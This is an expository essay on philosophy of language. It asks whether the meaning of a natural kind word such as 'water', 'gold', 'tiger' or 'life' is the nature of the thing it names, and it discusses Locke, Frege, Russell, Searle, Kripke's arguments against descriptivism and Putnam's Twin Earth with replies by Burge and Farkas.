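# Is the Meaning of a Word the Nature of the Thing It Refers To? Reference, Natural Kinds and the Word 'Life'

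## What the question asks: words, things and kinds of definition

'Water', 'gold', 'tiger' and 'life' are words for kinds of thing that people found in nature rather than invented. Philosophers of language have long disagreed about how the meaning of such a word relates to the nature of the thing it refers to. Someone who asks "What is water?" may want a dictionary definition of the word, or may want to know what the stuff in rivers is made of. Because both questions have the same wording in English, it is easy to answer one and think you have answered the other.

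The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) distinguishes the two questions by what has to be investigated to answer them. Lexicographers, who want the meaning of a word, investigate how people use and understand it. Chemists, who want to know what the thing is, investigate the thing itself.

The difference hardly matters for 'bachelor'. In *Defining 'Life'*, a paper about the search for life on other planets, the philosopher Cleland and the planetary scientist Chyba (2002) take it as the classic case of a word that a definition can capture, and define it as an unmarried human male. Nobody could discover by studying bachelors that some of them are married. The definition also fits a two-year-old boy, so Cleland and Chyba add 'adult', which requires deciding how old an adult is. In *Is Semantics Possible?*, the American philosopher Hilary Putnam (1970) prefers "man who has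 never been married", which, unlike 'unmarried', excludes widowers and divorced men. These disagreements are about the word, so we settle them by finding out how English speakers use it or by choosing where to draw the line. Examining divorced men more closely would not help.

With 'water', by contrast, people could do no better than list its properties, such as being wet, odourless, tasteless and good for thirst, until chemists had a theory of molecules. Cleland and Chyba point out that some other liquid might have all of those properties, and that different people would draw up different lists. Chemists then found that water is H2O. People who lived before that discovery used the word competently and taught it to their children, so in a plain sense they knew what 'water' meant without knowing what water was. Conversely, a chemist who speaks no English may know everything about H2O and never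 have heard the word.

This shows that the questions differ, but not yet that their answers do. Someone can know who the mayor is without knowing who owns the yellow house, even if the mayor owns it. Similarly, early speakers might have partly grasped a meaning that chemists later uncovered in full. Cleland and Chyba have a further reason to think the answers differ, which is that the stuff people call 'water' in everyday life is never only H2O. An opponent can reply that sea water is water with salt in it, so the word may still stand for the H2O.

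Reference is the relation between a word and what it stands for, as 'Dartmouth' stands for a certain English town. The extension of a word is all the things it correctly applies to. In *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975), Putnam gives the example of 'rabbit', whose extension is the set of all rabbits. He warns that the notion is tidier than real language, because 'tree' has borderline cases and the line between clear and borderline cases is itself blurred.

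Extension cannot be all there is to meaning. Suppose every creature with a heart also has a kidney, and vice versa. Then 'creature with a heart' and 'creature with a kidney' have the same extension but different meanings. Philosophers usually explain the difference by intension, a rule that gives a word's extension in each possible situation. In an imaginary world where some animals have hearts but no kidneys, the two phrases would apply to different creatures, so their intensions differ. Putnam complained that earlier writers had explained intension only as the "concept" that goes with a word, which is no clearer than 'meaning'. Defining intension as a rule is more exact, but it doesn't explain what makes a particular rule the one for 'water'.

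A natural kind, such as gold, is a grouping whose membership depends on how the world is and not on human convention. A parliament could change who counts as a bachelor by changing marriage law, but it could not turn brass into gold by renaming it. Putnam adds that natural kinds matter for explanation, since the features by which people recognise a lemon or an acid occur together because of an underlying nature. He took this nature to be chromosome structure for lemons and the capacity to donate protons for acids, and he left it to scientists, not students of language, to discover such natures.

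In the seventeenth century, John Locke firmly believed that things have underlying natures but denied that words have anything to do with them.

### Locke on gold and bats

Locke, in *An Essay Concerning Humane Understanding, Volume 2*, distinguished two senses of 'essence'. The real essence of gold is the hidden makeup of its "insensible parts", on which its colour, weight and other properties depend. Its nominal essence is the set of observable features by which people sort things under the name, such as being a yellow body of a certain weight, malleable, fusible and 'fixed' (fire does not drive it off as vapour). The two essences differ in the gold ring on Locke's finger but coincide in a triangle, because a space between three lines is both what the name signifies and the source of all the triangle's properties. Locke compared our knowledge of things like gold to that of a countryman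 who sees the hand of the great clock at Strasbourg move and hears the hour strike, but knows nothing of the wheels.

Locke held that the names of substances signify nominal essences only. He argued that people cannot sort things by a makeup they do not know. He also noted that chemists often found different properties in two parcels of sulphur or antimony, although both had a right to the name. If people sorted by real essence, this would be as impossible as two circles having different properties. Both arguments are now weaker for gold, because chemists know its atomic number and can attribute many odd results to impure samples. But Locke's underlying thought, that a word cannot be the sign of something of which the speaker has no idea, has lasted. If that is true, no ordinary speaker in 1689 could have used 'gold' to stand for whatever has gold's hidden makeup.

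Yet Locke noticed that people talk as if their words referred to real essences. Someone who says that gold is malleable means that whatever has the real essence of gold is malleable, not only that the stuff they call gold is. And when a person learns that gold dissolves in aqua regia, a mixture of strong acids, and adds this to their idea of gold, nobody supposes that they have begun to talk about a different metal. Locke considered this "secret" reference an abuse of language, but philosophers in the twentieth century thought that much the same habit was how such words properly work.

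Locke's example of the bat shows the disagreement. He wrote that asking whether a bat is a bird cannot mean asking whether a bat is something other than it is. For people who admit that their ideas of bats or birds are incomplete, the question is a real inquiry, which they pursue by checking whether bats have all the features they group under 'bird'. When one person affirms that a bat is a bird and another denies it, the question is only about what the words signify, since two people who agreed on that would see the answer at once. Locke suspected that most of the world's disputes were of this sort. Philosophers now call them verbal disputes, meaning disagreements that exist only because the parties use a word differently.

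Cleland and Chyba cite the same passage but draw a different conclusion. For them, the bat resembled birds without belonging to the kind, and people needed a better understanding of mammals and birds to see this. If they are right, two people could have agreed on every feature they associated with 'bird' and still have had a factual disagreement about whether bats are birds, which Locke's account rules out. The example can't decide between the two readings, because each already assumes a view of what 'bird' stood for before zoology developed.

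### What can count against a definition

People who argue over a definition often want it for different purposes, and the evidence that would refute it depends on the purpose.

A report of usage describes how speakers use a word, and it is wrong if they use the word differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes several degrees of success. A definition may have no actual counterexamples, it may have no possible counterexamples, or it may also capture the word's sense. "Water is H2O" has no possible counterexample if a widely discussed view about natural kind words is correct, but it does not give the sense of "water", so it fails as a report of what English speakers have in mind.

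A stipulation assigns a word a meaning by decision, and that meaning need not match earlier use. If a writer defines a 'raimex', to use the encyclopedia's example, as a rational, imaginative, experiencing being, no survey or experiment can show the definition to be false. Readers can still object that the word is useless, or that the writer keeps slipping back into an older sense. Locke thought that anyone who changes the common use of a word should tell other people. Explication lies between report and stipulation. It replaces a vague word with a more exact one chosen for a purpose, keeping the central uses and stipulating the rest. The fair objection to an explication is that it does not serve that purpose.

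An ideal definition gives conditions that are each necessary and together sufficient for a word to apply. One counterexample is enough to refute it. A two-year-old boy is an unmarried human male but not a bachelor, so "unmarried human male" fails as a definition of 'bachelor'. A definition also fails if it excludes something the word applies to. Putnam found many such cases among natural kind words. For example, a green lemon is still a lemon, and a tiger with three legs is still a tiger. Calling a definition 'ideal' describes its form but doesn't settle what makes it correct. Geometers can stipulate an ideal definition of 'triangle' even though nobody has ever drawn a perfectly straight line, whereas an ideal definition of 'bachelor' has to match how people use the word.

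A theoretical identity states what a kind has been discovered to be, such as "water is H2O" or "gold is the element with atomic number 79". Only investigation of the stuff itself can overturn it. The American philosopher Saul Kripke became the best-known defender of the importance of such statements with his 1970 lectures, *Naming and Necessity*. He allowed that the whole theory of atoms and molecules behind them could turn out to be false. Chemists would then have been wrong about water, even though nobody had misused the word "water". Cleland and Chyba observe that "water is H2O" began as a testable conjecture and became precise by coming to look like a stipulation, but they still think it better to call it a discovery. That seems right, because an experiment could in principle refute it, which would be impossible if it were a stipulation.

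The dispute over how to define 'life' is hard to settle partly because the same sentence can serve more than one of these purposes.

### Three distinctions among truths

Philosophers have also sorted truths in three ways that are easy to run together.

Philosophers call a statement analytic if it is true because of what it means, as "Bachelors are unmarried" is. "Some bachelors live in Dartmouth" is not analytic, because whether it is true depends on who lives there.

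Another distinction concerns knowledge. A truth is a priori if someone can know it without relying on experience, and a posteriori if knowing it takes investigation. Kripke stressed the word 'can'. A person who learns from a computer that a large number is prime relies on experience of computers, but someone who did the calculation could know the same thing a priori.

The remaining distinction is between necessary truths, which could not have been otherwise, and contingent truths, which could have been. Whether a truth is necessary does not depend on what anyone knows. Kripke illustrated this with Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. The conjecture is either necessarily true or necessarily false, but when he lectured in 1970, mathematicians had neither proved nor refuted it.

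Kripke argued that the last two distinctions do not coincide. He gave examples of statements that hold in every possible situation but cannot be known by thought alone, and of statements that can be known without looking at the world but could have been false. To see the second kind, suppose that someone fixes the metric system by declaring one metre to be the length of a certain stick at a certain moment. That person knows, without measuring, that the stick was then one metre long. But somebody might have heated the stick beforehand, and then it would have been longer than a metre. So the statement is a priori and contingent. The declaration settled which length 'one metre' refers to, but did not make the phrase a synonym of 'the length of the stick'. In Kripke's terms, 'one metre' is a rigid designator, one that picks out the same thing in every possible situation in which that thing exists,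 and 'the length of the stick' is not.

By contrast, people had to investigate to find out that water is H2O. Kripke nevertheless argued, later in *Naming and Necessity*, that this truth is necessary. He held that a liquid that looked and felt like water but had a different structure would be a sort of fool's water, in imaginary situations as much as in the real world. Even someone who doubts his argument can accept that a truth could be necessary without being knowable just from knowing the language.

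There may also be fewer analytic truths about natural kinds than philosophers used to think. Immanuel Kant gave "gold is a yellow metal" as something a person can know just by examining the concept of gold. Kripke asked what would happen if the yellow colour proved to be an optical illusion, common in the places where people mine gold. He thought the newspapers would announce that gold was blue, not that there was no gold.

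### The possible answers

One answer is that the meaning of 'water' is the nature of water. On this view, people can use a word well for centuries without fully knowing what it means, because knowing English is not enough to know that water is H2O.

At the other extreme is the answer that a word's meaning is independent of the thing's nature. The meaning might consist in a set of familiar features, as Locke held, or in a pattern of use. On this view, discoveries about water never reveal what 'water' meant all along, though they may lead people to give the word a new meaning. Fool's gold is a problem for this answer. A prospector who learns that his shiny lumps are iron pyrites says that he was mistaken, not that they were gold until the definition changed.

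The middle answer is that a word's meaning depends partly on the nature of the thing it refers to. That nature helps determine what the word covers, but the meaning also includes something else, such as the features speakers use to identify the thing.

Putnam traced the difficulty to two assumptions that most philosophers had held together. The first is that knowing what a word means is being in a certain psychological state. The second is that a word's meaning determines its extension, the things it applies to. Together they imply that a speaker's psychological state determines the word's extension. Putnam argued that nothing could satisfy both assumptions, using the example of Twin Earth, an imaginary planet where the liquid that passes for water is not H2O. A philosopher who gives up the first assumption can count a thing's nature as some or all of the meaning of its name. A philosopher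 who gives up the second can hold that meanings are in the head but that what words apply to depends on the world. Some of the disagreement is then about what to call 'meaning'.

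## The view that meaning is a description speakers have in mind

Locke thought that 'gold' applies to whatever has the observable features people group under the name. This is an early form of descriptivism, the view that a word refers to whatever fits the description speakers associate with it. If a speaker thinks of tigers as large, striped, four-legged cats, then on this view the speaker's word 'tiger' refers to whatever animals fit that description.

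Modern philosophers developed the view mainly for proper names, such as 'Aristotle', so the arguments about kind words have to start with names. In the nineteenth century, John Stuart Mill held that a name stands for its bearer without describing it. 'Dartmouth' suggests a town at the mouth of the River Dart, but if the river changed course, people could keep the name without contradicting themselves. Kripke thinks Mill was more or less right about names, but admits that Mill seems to leave unexplained how anyone can use 'Napoleon' to refer to Napoleon, whom nobody alive can point to. Descriptivists have a natural answer, which is that the name refers to whoever fits the description a speaker would give if asked who Napoleon was, such as "the emperor of the French who lost at Waterloo".

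### Frege, Russell and Searle

The German logician Gottlob Frege had another reason for thinking that names have descriptive content. People once used 'Hesperus' for a bright body they saw in the evening and 'Phosphorus' for one they saw in the morning. Astronomers then discovered that both were the planet Venus. If a name contributed only its bearer to a sentence, "Hesperus is Phosphorus" would be no more informative than "Hesperus is Hesperus". Frege therefore distinguished a name's reference, which is Venus in both cases, from its sense, which is the way the name presents that thing. The two names have different senses, roughly 'the bright body seen in the evening' and 'the bright body seen in the morning', so astronomers could discover that one planet fits both. The same puzzle arises for words for kinds, since "water is H2O" was a discovery, unlike "water is water".

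Frege saw that speakers may attach different senses to the same name. Someone who understands 'Aristotle' as 'the teacher of Alexander the Great who was born in Stagira' will find "Aristotle was born in Stagira" trivial, while someone who thinks of him as Plato's pupil will learn something from it. Frege tolerated these differences in everyday language, as long as both speakers referred to the same man.

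The British philosopher Bertrand Russell held that ordinary names are abbreviated descriptions. He thought the only genuine names are words like 'this', when speakers use them for something they are directly acquainted with. His view makes good sense of how someone can deny that a person existed without first referring to that person. According to Russell, a speaker who says "Aristotle never existed" is denying that anyone fits the description that 'Aristotle' abbreviates.

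In 1958 the American philosopher John Searle proposed a looser connection between names and descriptions. *Searle on Analyticity, Necessity, and Proper Names* (Zvolenszky 2012) quotes the central passage, in which Searle says it is a contingent fact that Aristotle ever went into teaching, but a necessary fact that he had at least some of the properties people commonly attribute to him. Most philosophers have read this as a cluster theory, on which a name refers to whatever satisfies enough of a set of descriptions. Kripke compares it to a vote among shareholders, because some properties count for more than others. If nothing gets enough of the vote, the name refers to nothing.

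Mill did not extend his view of names to general words. He thought 'human being' has an ideal definition in terms of properties such as rationality and animality. Frege and Russell disagreed with him about names like 'Aristotle' but, on Kripke's account, agreed with him about general words like 'cow'.

If this view were right, a competent speaker could define 'tiger' by reflecting on the description they already have in mind, though a cluster of descriptions might take some patience to spell out. A zoologist might find that some animal in a zoo does not fit the definition, or that nothing alive fits it any more, but no discovery about tigers could show that the definition itself was wrong.

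In *Fruits of the Causal Theory of Reference*, Soames (2023) distinguishes two versions of the view. Strong descriptivism holds that the description gives the word's meaning, while weak descriptivism holds only that the description determines what the word refers to. One of Kripke's three arguments works only against the strong version.

### Kripke's three arguments

The argument from possibility starts from the premise that Aristotle might never have taught Alexander. If 'Aristotle' meant 'the teacher of Alexander', then when we described an imaginary history, we would have to use the name for whoever taught Alexander in it, and there would be no possible history in which Aristotle existed but did not teach Alexander. Since there clearly is one, the name does not mean the description. A defender can reply that the teacher of Alexander, meaning the man who in fact taught him, might not have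 taught him either. Kripke agrees, but notes that the man would then not have been the teacher of Alexander, whereas he would still have been Aristotle. Weak descriptivism survives this argument, because a speaker can use a description to pick out a man and then talk about what that man might have done instead.

The argument from knowledge applies to both versions. If a description determines what a word refers to, anyone who understands the word can know without investigating that the thing, if it exists, fits the description. But speakers could discover that it does not, as in Kripke's story of the gold that turns out to be blue. Kripke also discusses a dictionary that describes the tiger as a large, carnivorous, four-legged cat, tawny yellow with blackish stripes and a white belly. He argues that if an illusion had made a three-legged species look four-legged to the explorers who first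 described tigers, we would say that tigers have three legs. He adds that the description might also be wrong about the stripes, colour and diet.

An imaginary illusion is weak evidence of how people would talk, but Kripke also gives a real case. Biblical scholars generally hold that Jonah was a real prophet but that the story of the fish, and even his journey to preach at Nineveh, are legend. If descriptivism were true and the story supplied the description, these scholars would be contradicting themselves, which they plainly are not.

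Kripke allows exceptions. If the astronomer Leverrier named Neptune before anyone had seen it, as the planet responsible for certain irregularities in the orbits of other planets, then he knew without looking that Neptune, if it existed, caused them. The London police may have introduced 'Jack the Ripper' in the same way. So Kripke's conclusion is about how most names work, and a descriptivist can still say that these few get their meaning from descriptions.

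According to the argument from ignorance and error, the description view requires speakers to know too much. If a description determines reference, everyone who uses a name successfully must have a description that fits exactly one thing, and that thing must be what the name refers to. Both requirements fail. Many people know only that Richard Feynman was "a physicist or something", which fits thousands of people, yet they use 'Feynman' to talk about Feynman. Others can describe Einstein only as the man who discovered relativity, and relativity only as Einstein's theory, which is circular.

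Sometimes the description a speaker has in mind fits the wrong person. Many people have heard only that the logician Kurt Gödel proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Kripke imagines that a man called Schmidt did the work and that Gödel got hold of the manuscript. On the descriptivist view, those people would then be talking about Schmidt whenever they said 'Gödel', which Kripke finds plainly false. In a real case, people credit the mathematician Peano with the axioms named after him, although Richard Dedekind discovered them first. Nobody thinks that 'Peano' therefore refers to Dedekind.

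The Gödel story is less clear-cut than Kripke suggests. Soames points out that people discussing why "Gödel" made a certain move in the proof may well be talking about Schmidt. But that depends on the conversation and doesn't make Schmidt the bearer of the name. Kripke expects that speakers who learned the truth would take back what they had said.

### Can a better description save the view?

Kripke's cases are easy to extend to theories that use a weighted cluster of descriptions instead of a single one. Cluster theories are one reply to the original arguments because they tolerate some mistakes. A tiger with three legs, for example, still counts as a tiger because of its stripes, diet and shape. But Aristotle might have done none of the things people know him for, and the explorers might have been wrong about every feature of the tiger.

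Zvolenszky thinks that philosophers have been unfair to Searle. She argues that he used "necessary" to mean that something follows from the rules of language. He was talking about Aristotle as he actually was, not about a possible history in which Aristotle became a carpenter, so she concludes that the argument from possibility doesn't refute his claim. In her view he also treated the descriptions as presuppositions of using a name, not as its meaning, which puts him closer to Kripke than to Frege. This may well be the right way to read Searle. But if the rules of language guarantee that Aristotle had some of the properties in the cluster, a competent speaker should be able to know this without investigation, and the case of Jonah suggests otherwise.

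Another problem for the cluster theory, which Zvolenszky reports from other philosophers, is whose descriptions count. If each speaker has a separate cluster, 'Aristotle' means one thing for a historian and another for a schoolchild. If the whole community pools its descriptions, 'Cicero' and 'Tully', two names for the same Roman, will probably have the same cluster. "Cicero is Tully" should then be trivial, and the theory can no longer solve the puzzle that made Frege's view attractive.

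Another repair ties the description to the actual world. On this view, 'Aristotle' means 'the actual teacher of Alexander', the person who taught Alexander in the history that really happened. When we talk about a history in which he stayed at home and never taught Alexander, the phrase still picks out the same man, so the argument from possibility no longer applies. Two-dimensional semantics, which gives a word two intensions instead of one, develops this idea.

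Soames objects that the repaired description still differs in meaning from the name. Suppose that, in a different history, Bill believes that Aristotle was a philosopher. To believe this, Bill must think about Aristotle. If the name meant 'the actual teacher of Alexander', he would also have to think about our history, which he knows nothing about. The philosopher David Kaplan's operator 'dthat' avoids this problem by turning a description into a term whose whole content is the object described. But then 'Hesperus' and 'Phosphorus' have the same content, so Frege's puzzle returns.

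Neither point threatens weak descriptivism, because both concern meaning. The more serious objection is that adding 'actual' doesn't solve the problems of knowledge, ignorance and error. People could still discover that Aristotle did not actually teach Alexander, and a speaker who knows only that Feynman was a physicist still can't single him out with 'the actual physicist'.

The repair also commits descriptivists to the view that the nature of a kind helps determine what the word for it covers. Suppose 'water' means 'the substance that actually fills the rivers'. That substance is H2O, so the word stands for H2O even when we talk about Twin Earth.

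### Descriptions of the chain itself

Kripke's alternative to descriptivism is a chain of communication. Parents name a baby, their friends pick up the name, and other people pick it up from the friends. A speaker far down the chain refers to the person who was named, even after forgetting who passed the name on. The American philosopher David Lewis thought descriptivism could be rescued by putting this chain into the description, a view called causal descriptivism. He thought Kripke had refuted only the versions that rely on descriptions of famous deeds and other peculiarities. The sense of a name might instead be, in a phrase Soames quotes, "the place I have heard of under the name 'Toromeo'". For a kind word, the description would be something like 'whatever kind the people I learned the word from call "tiger"'.

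Soames reports the philosopher Frank Jackson's argument that some such description must exist. Jackson argues that facts determine what a word refers to, so it must be possible to state a theory of those facts. We would test the theory against what ordinary speakers take the word to refer to in various situations. If it passes, speakers must have been following it implicitly, and we can turn it into a description that they implicitly associate with the word. Soames finds it suspicious that anyone could work out in advance what form an empirical theory must take. Kripke, who credits the philosopher Robert Nozick with a similar observation, thought that a description obtained this way would be nothing like the ones Frege, Russell and Searle had in mind.

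The description must not be circular. The English philosopher William Kneale proposed that 'Socrates' means 'the individual called "Socrates"'. Kripke replies that someone who resolves to use 'Glunk' for the man he calls 'Glunk' has not picked out anybody. P. F. Strawson avoided the circle by letting speakers rely on one another, so that a speaker might use 'Gödel' to mean the man Jones calls 'Gödel'. But speakers can misremember whom they learned a name from. Suppose someone learned 'Cicero' from Smith, who uses it for the Roman orator, but now believes he got it from Jones, who uses it for a German spy. Kripke thinks the speaker still refers to the orator. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical causal theories* makes the general point that people who borrow a name need not remember whom they borrowed it from.

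*In Defense of Historical Chain-Descriptivism* avoids this problem with a more careful description, roughly 'the object referred to by the person I learned the name from', whoever that person was. The speaker in Kripke's story in fact learned 'Cicero' from Smith, so the description picks out the orator. The description is not circular as long as the chain of speakers goes back to someone who picked out the thing in some other way.

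With enough care, then, a causal descriptivist can probably match Kripke's verdict on every case. Soames grants that a sophisticated speaker may believe that her word has inherited its reference from other people's use. But he objects that this description is true of the thing because she has already inherited a way of referring to it, so the description can't be what determines her reference. This seems right. A three-year-old who shouts "Tiger!" at the zoo is talking about tigers, and it is hard to believe that she does so by thinking about reference. A descriptivist can say that the thought is implicit, but it would then explain nothing that the chain of use doesn't already explain.

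Even if causal descriptivism is true, it gives up most of what made descriptivism interesting as an answer to "What is a tiger?". Earlier descriptivists thought a speaker who reflected would come up with stripes and legs. Causal descriptivists think the speaker would come up with 'the kind that other people call "tiger"', which someone could recite without knowing whether tigers are animals or plants. Raatikainen, in *Theories of Reference*, doubts whether the two sides still share an understanding of what a theory of reference should explain. It might be meant to explain what makes a word refer to a thing, which they now agree about in nearly every case, or what a competent speaker knows about the thing, which causal descriptivists have conceded may be almost nothing.

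The description view is more plausible when nobody can point to a sample of what a word refers to. Eighteenth-century chemists explained burning by phlogiston, a substance that burning things supposedly gave off. Hao's *Refining the Causal Descriptivist Theory for Scientific Terms* discusses the worry that if 'phlogiston' simply referred to whatever causes combustion, it would have referred to oxygen, and "phlogiston exists" would have been true. The philosopher Stathis Psillos therefore required that a term's referent cause the phenomena in the way the description specifies. But a detailed description may include errors and so fit nothing. Early physicists, for example, firmly believed that an electron has a definite position and momentum at all times, and quantum mechanics showed that it doesn't.

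Hao's solution is to describe the experiment. In 1774 Joseph Priestley focused sunlight on mercuric oxide and collected a gas that he called 'dephlogisticated air', because he thought it contained no phlogiston. His theory was wrong, but the gas was oxygen, and chemists can still make oxygen by his method. Hao concludes that Priestley referred to oxygen, and that a description can stay true when theories change if it includes the experimental set-up. She restricts this account to unobservable things, and even for these she holds that the meaning of the term is only the thing it refers to, so the description connects the term to the thing without defining it.

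### From names to kind words

The argument from knowledge is the easiest to extend to kind words. It requires only that people could be wrong about the features they use to recognise a kind, and they often have been. It doesn't depend on any view about other possible worlds.

The argument from ignorance applies less widely to kind words than to names. Most people can say much more about water or tigers than about Feynman, and what they say may well single out the kind. The argument works better for less familiar kinds. Someone who knows only that titanium is a metal can still ask whether a bicycle frame is made of titanium.

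Speakers can be wrong even about familiar kinds. Suppose that the animals people call tigers turned out to be plain and three-legged, while an unexplored valley held large, striped, four-legged cats. It would be odd to conclude that people had been talking about the cats in the valley all along. Kripke makes a related point about animals that look just like tigers but turn out to be reptiles. He thinks we would not say that some tigers are reptiles, because those animals are not the same species as the ones we called tigers.

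These are Kripke's judgements about what people would say, and other speakers may not share them. Devitt and Porter (2021) hoped that the experiments in *Testing the Reference of Biological Kind Terms* would support him, but they came to think that some words for kinds are probably descriptive.

The argument from possibility needs the most additional support when it is extended from names to words for kinds. Any bachelor might have married, but this does not show that 'bachelor' means something other than 'unmarried man', because he would then not have been a bachelor. Similarly, the argument about tigers needs two premises: that a particular tiger might have been born without stripes, and that it would still have been a tiger. Most people will accept the second premise, but this requires a judgement about what it takes to belong to the kind, which the argument about Aristotle did not.

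Kripke's example of light illustrates the extra step. People identify light as what enables them to see, but light would still have existed if everyone had been blind. And if sound waves had given people visual impressions, those waves would not have been light. So 'light' does not mean 'whatever enables people to see'. These judgements require us to recognise the same phenomenon in a situation where its familiar effects are missing. We can simply imagine Aristotle living a different life, but for light, water or tigers we need an account of what makes a thing in the imagined situation the same kind of thing as the ones we know. Kripke's answer is its underlying structure, but a person could accept all three of his arguments against descriptivism and still reject that answer.

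## The view that a thing's underlying nature decides what a word covers

Putnam's *Meaning and Reference* (1973) gave much the same account of words like 'water' and 'gold' as Kripke had given in his lectures, although the two had begun to work it out independently. People attach such a word to samples of something, and from then on it covers whatever is of the same kind. Things are of the same kind if they share an underlying nature, which people may not discover for centuries. This is a form of semantic externalism, the view that what a word means depends partly on facts outside the speaker's mind. Some philosophers still think the best-known argument for externalism rests on a mistake, so the philosopher Sarah Sawyer exaggerates slightly when she says in the New Statesman (2025), "We're all externalists now."

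### Naming a kind from samples

Kripke imagines somebody naming gold by pointing to a pile of items and declaring that 'gold' stands for the substance that almost all of them consist of. He says "almost all" because the pile may contain a few lumps of fool's gold. The speaker does not have to list any features of gold, and so can be wrong about its colour or weight and still name it. Kripke admits that this ceremony is artificial, since several peoples may have found gold independently and nobody could now identify the original sample. But he thinks that words for natural kinds generally get their reference in some such way.

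Naming can go wrong in more serious ways. If the pile turned out to hold two quite different substances, Kripke thinks people might say that there are two kinds of gold, or stop using the word. Or suppose explorers announce a new species because they think its members have no tails, but the animals turn out to be ordinary foxes with tails. Kripke's view implies that the new species does not exist, even though all the animals in the sample belong to a single kind. So what a word covers depends on what people thought they were naming as well as on the nature of the samples.

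Once a word has a reference, people must work out which new things it applies to. At first they go by features such as colour and weight, but Kripke treats these as provisional. The first samples of gold might all have been yellow by chance, and prospectors might later find white gold. Scientists look for better tests, and eventually for the nature of the kind, such as gold's atomic number. Kripke denies that discovering this number changed the meaning of 'gold', because people had always used the word for a kind whose nature they might one day discover. For the same reason, he thinks that a biologist who denies that whales are fish is correcting other people, not using 'fish' in a new sense. Locke would have said the opposite, since he thought that two people arguing over whether a bat is a bird were disagreeing only about words.

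Most people who use the word 'gold' have never named any samples, and some have never seen gold. They get the word from other speakers, through the same sort of chain that connects people today with Aristotle. Kripke thinks the chain preserves the reference only if each person who picks up a word intends to use it for the same thing as the person they heard it from. Someone who hears the name 'Napoleon' and gives it to a pet aardvark has no such intention, so their word does not refer to the emperor. The reference can also change without anyone intending it to. 'Santa Claus' may go back to a historical saint, but children who use the name are probably not talking about him.

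Because of such cases, Kripke said he was offering a better picture of reference, not a set of necessary and sufficient conditions for it. He also pointed out that the picture does not explain reference in terms of something else, since it relies on speakers intending to refer to the same thing as others do.

### Twin Earth

Putnam argues for the account with a thought experiment. Twin Earth is a planet exactly like Earth, except that its rivers, lakes and rain contain a liquid with a complicated formula, which Putnam shortens to XYZ, instead of H2O. At normal temperatures and pressures nobody can tell this liquid from water, and English speakers on Twin Earth call it 'water'. Visitors from Earth would at first suppose that the word had the same meaning on both planets. After analysing the liquid, they would report that on Twin Earth 'water' means XYZ.

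These visitors know some chemistry, so Putnam moves the story back to about 1750, when nobody on Earth knew that water contains hydrogen and oxygen and nobody on Twin Earth knew about XYZ. Oscar, an ordinary speaker on Earth, has a counterpart, Twin Oscar, with the same appearance, feelings and interior monologue. Each has the same beliefs about the liquid he calls 'water'. Putnam nevertheless holds that Oscar's word applied to H2O and Twin Oscar's to XYZ, just as the word did on each planet in 1950. Chemists would have needed about fifty years to discover that the two men understood the word differently.

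The argument runs as follows:

1. In 1750, Oscar and Twin Oscar are in the same psychological state when they use the word 'water'.
2. Oscar's word applies to H2O and not to XYZ, and Twin Oscar's word applies to XYZ and not to H2O.
3. If a speaker's psychological state determined what a word applies to, then two speakers in the same state would have words that apply to the same things.
4. Therefore, a speaker's psychological state does not determine what a word applies to.

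This conclusion is about what words apply to. To reach one about meaning, Putnam adds that words for natural kinds differ in meaning if they apply to different things. Oscar and Twin Oscar then mean different things by 'water', and Putnam can say that "'meanings' just ain't in the head". According to lecture notes from the University of Washington, the slogan is not quite fair to his opponents, since Frege, for example, did not think that meanings were mental things. Putnam is attacking the view that what is in a speaker's head determines which meaning the speaker's word has.

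Most of the controversy is about whether Oscar's word in 1750 excluded XYZ. Putnam argues that it did by considering someone who explains the word by pointing to a glass and saying "This is water". The speaker assumes that the stuff in the glass is the same liquid as most of what other people call 'water'. If the glass turns out to contain gin, the speaker will take the explanation back. But if the assumption is right, something is water if and only if it is the same liquid as the stuff in the glass, and it may take any amount of research to find out whether it is. Oscar would probably have called XYZ 'water' if he had come across some, but according to Putnam he would have been mistaken, because he would have wrongly thought it was the same liquid as the one in Lake Michigan. On Putnam's view, people in 1850 would have avoided this mistake without having changed the meaning of the word.

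### Are the twins alike, and did their words differ?

Human bodies consist largely of water, so if Oscar's body contains H2O and Twin Oscar's contains XYZ, they are not physical duplicates. A critic might suspect that the difference in their words comes from this difference inside them. *Twin-Earth Externalism and Concept Possession* treats this as an inessential detail which readers should ignore. The American philosopher Tyler Burge (1982), in *Other Bodies*, gives a better reply by switching to the word 'aluminium', since neither twin needs to have any aluminium in his body. Putnam had already described another version of Twin Earth where people make their pots and pans from molybdenum and call it 'aluminium', and only a metallurgist could tell the difference. The objection therefore applies only to Putnam's choice of example and does not affect his argument.

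Burge thinks Putnam overlooked another difference between the twins. When Oscar hopes there is some water nearby, Twin Oscar cannot be hoping for the same thing, because he has never come across water or heard of it. He hopes for the other liquid, which Burge calls 'twater'. If this is right, the twins do not have the same thoughts, and Putnam was wrong to say that their psychological states are the same. But Putnam's argument is easy to repair. The twins are still alike in their sensations, their behaviour and everything else we can describe without mentioning what their thoughts are about, so none of this settles what they are thinking about, let alone what their words apply to. Putnam later accepted Burge's point.

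A more serious objection is that anyone who hears the story today has learned that water is H2O and that chemists classify substances by their structure, and may be reading this knowledge back into Oscar's word. Burge leaves out the 1750 version, partly because he finds it harder to interpret. In his version, scientists on each planet already know the formula, but the twins haven't heard about it.

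Farkas (2003) objects in *Does Twin Earth Rest on a Mistake?* that the features of our samples do not affect our concepts just by being there. If all the cracks someone has ever seen were less than half a centimetre deep, their word 'crack' still covers deeper ones, because they don't care how deep a crack is. Likewise, the structure of water affects what 'water' covers only if speakers treat structure as relevant. Farkas doubts that people in 1750 could have settled in advance which differences in structure would count if they had no idea what such a structure might be. She allows that the Twin Earth argument is more convincing if the twins know about molecules in general and intend 'water' to cover whatever has the same molecular structure as the liquid around them, even though they don't know what that structure is.

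Even then, Farkas thinks the argument shows very little, because the twins' words apply to different liquids only in the way that 'I' refers to different people when Oscar and Twin Oscar use it. Nobody thinks this makes the meaning of 'I' depend on the speaker's surroundings.

Putnam compared 'water' to 'I', saying that water is whatever bears a certain similarity to the water around here. But he refused to conclude that 'water' has the same meaning on Earth and Twin Earth. Suppose it did, and people on Twin Earth gradually came to pronounce their word 'quaxel'. A change in pronunciation is not a change in meaning, so 'water' and 'quaxel' would mean the same although they stood for different liquids. Putnam found this hard to believe. Burge rejects the comparison with 'I', and he seems to be right. 'I' changes its reference from one speaker of English to the next, whereas 'water' in English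 stands for the same stuff whoever uses it and wherever they are. It refers to something else only if we switch to the language of Twin Earth, and any word can change its reference if we switch languages.

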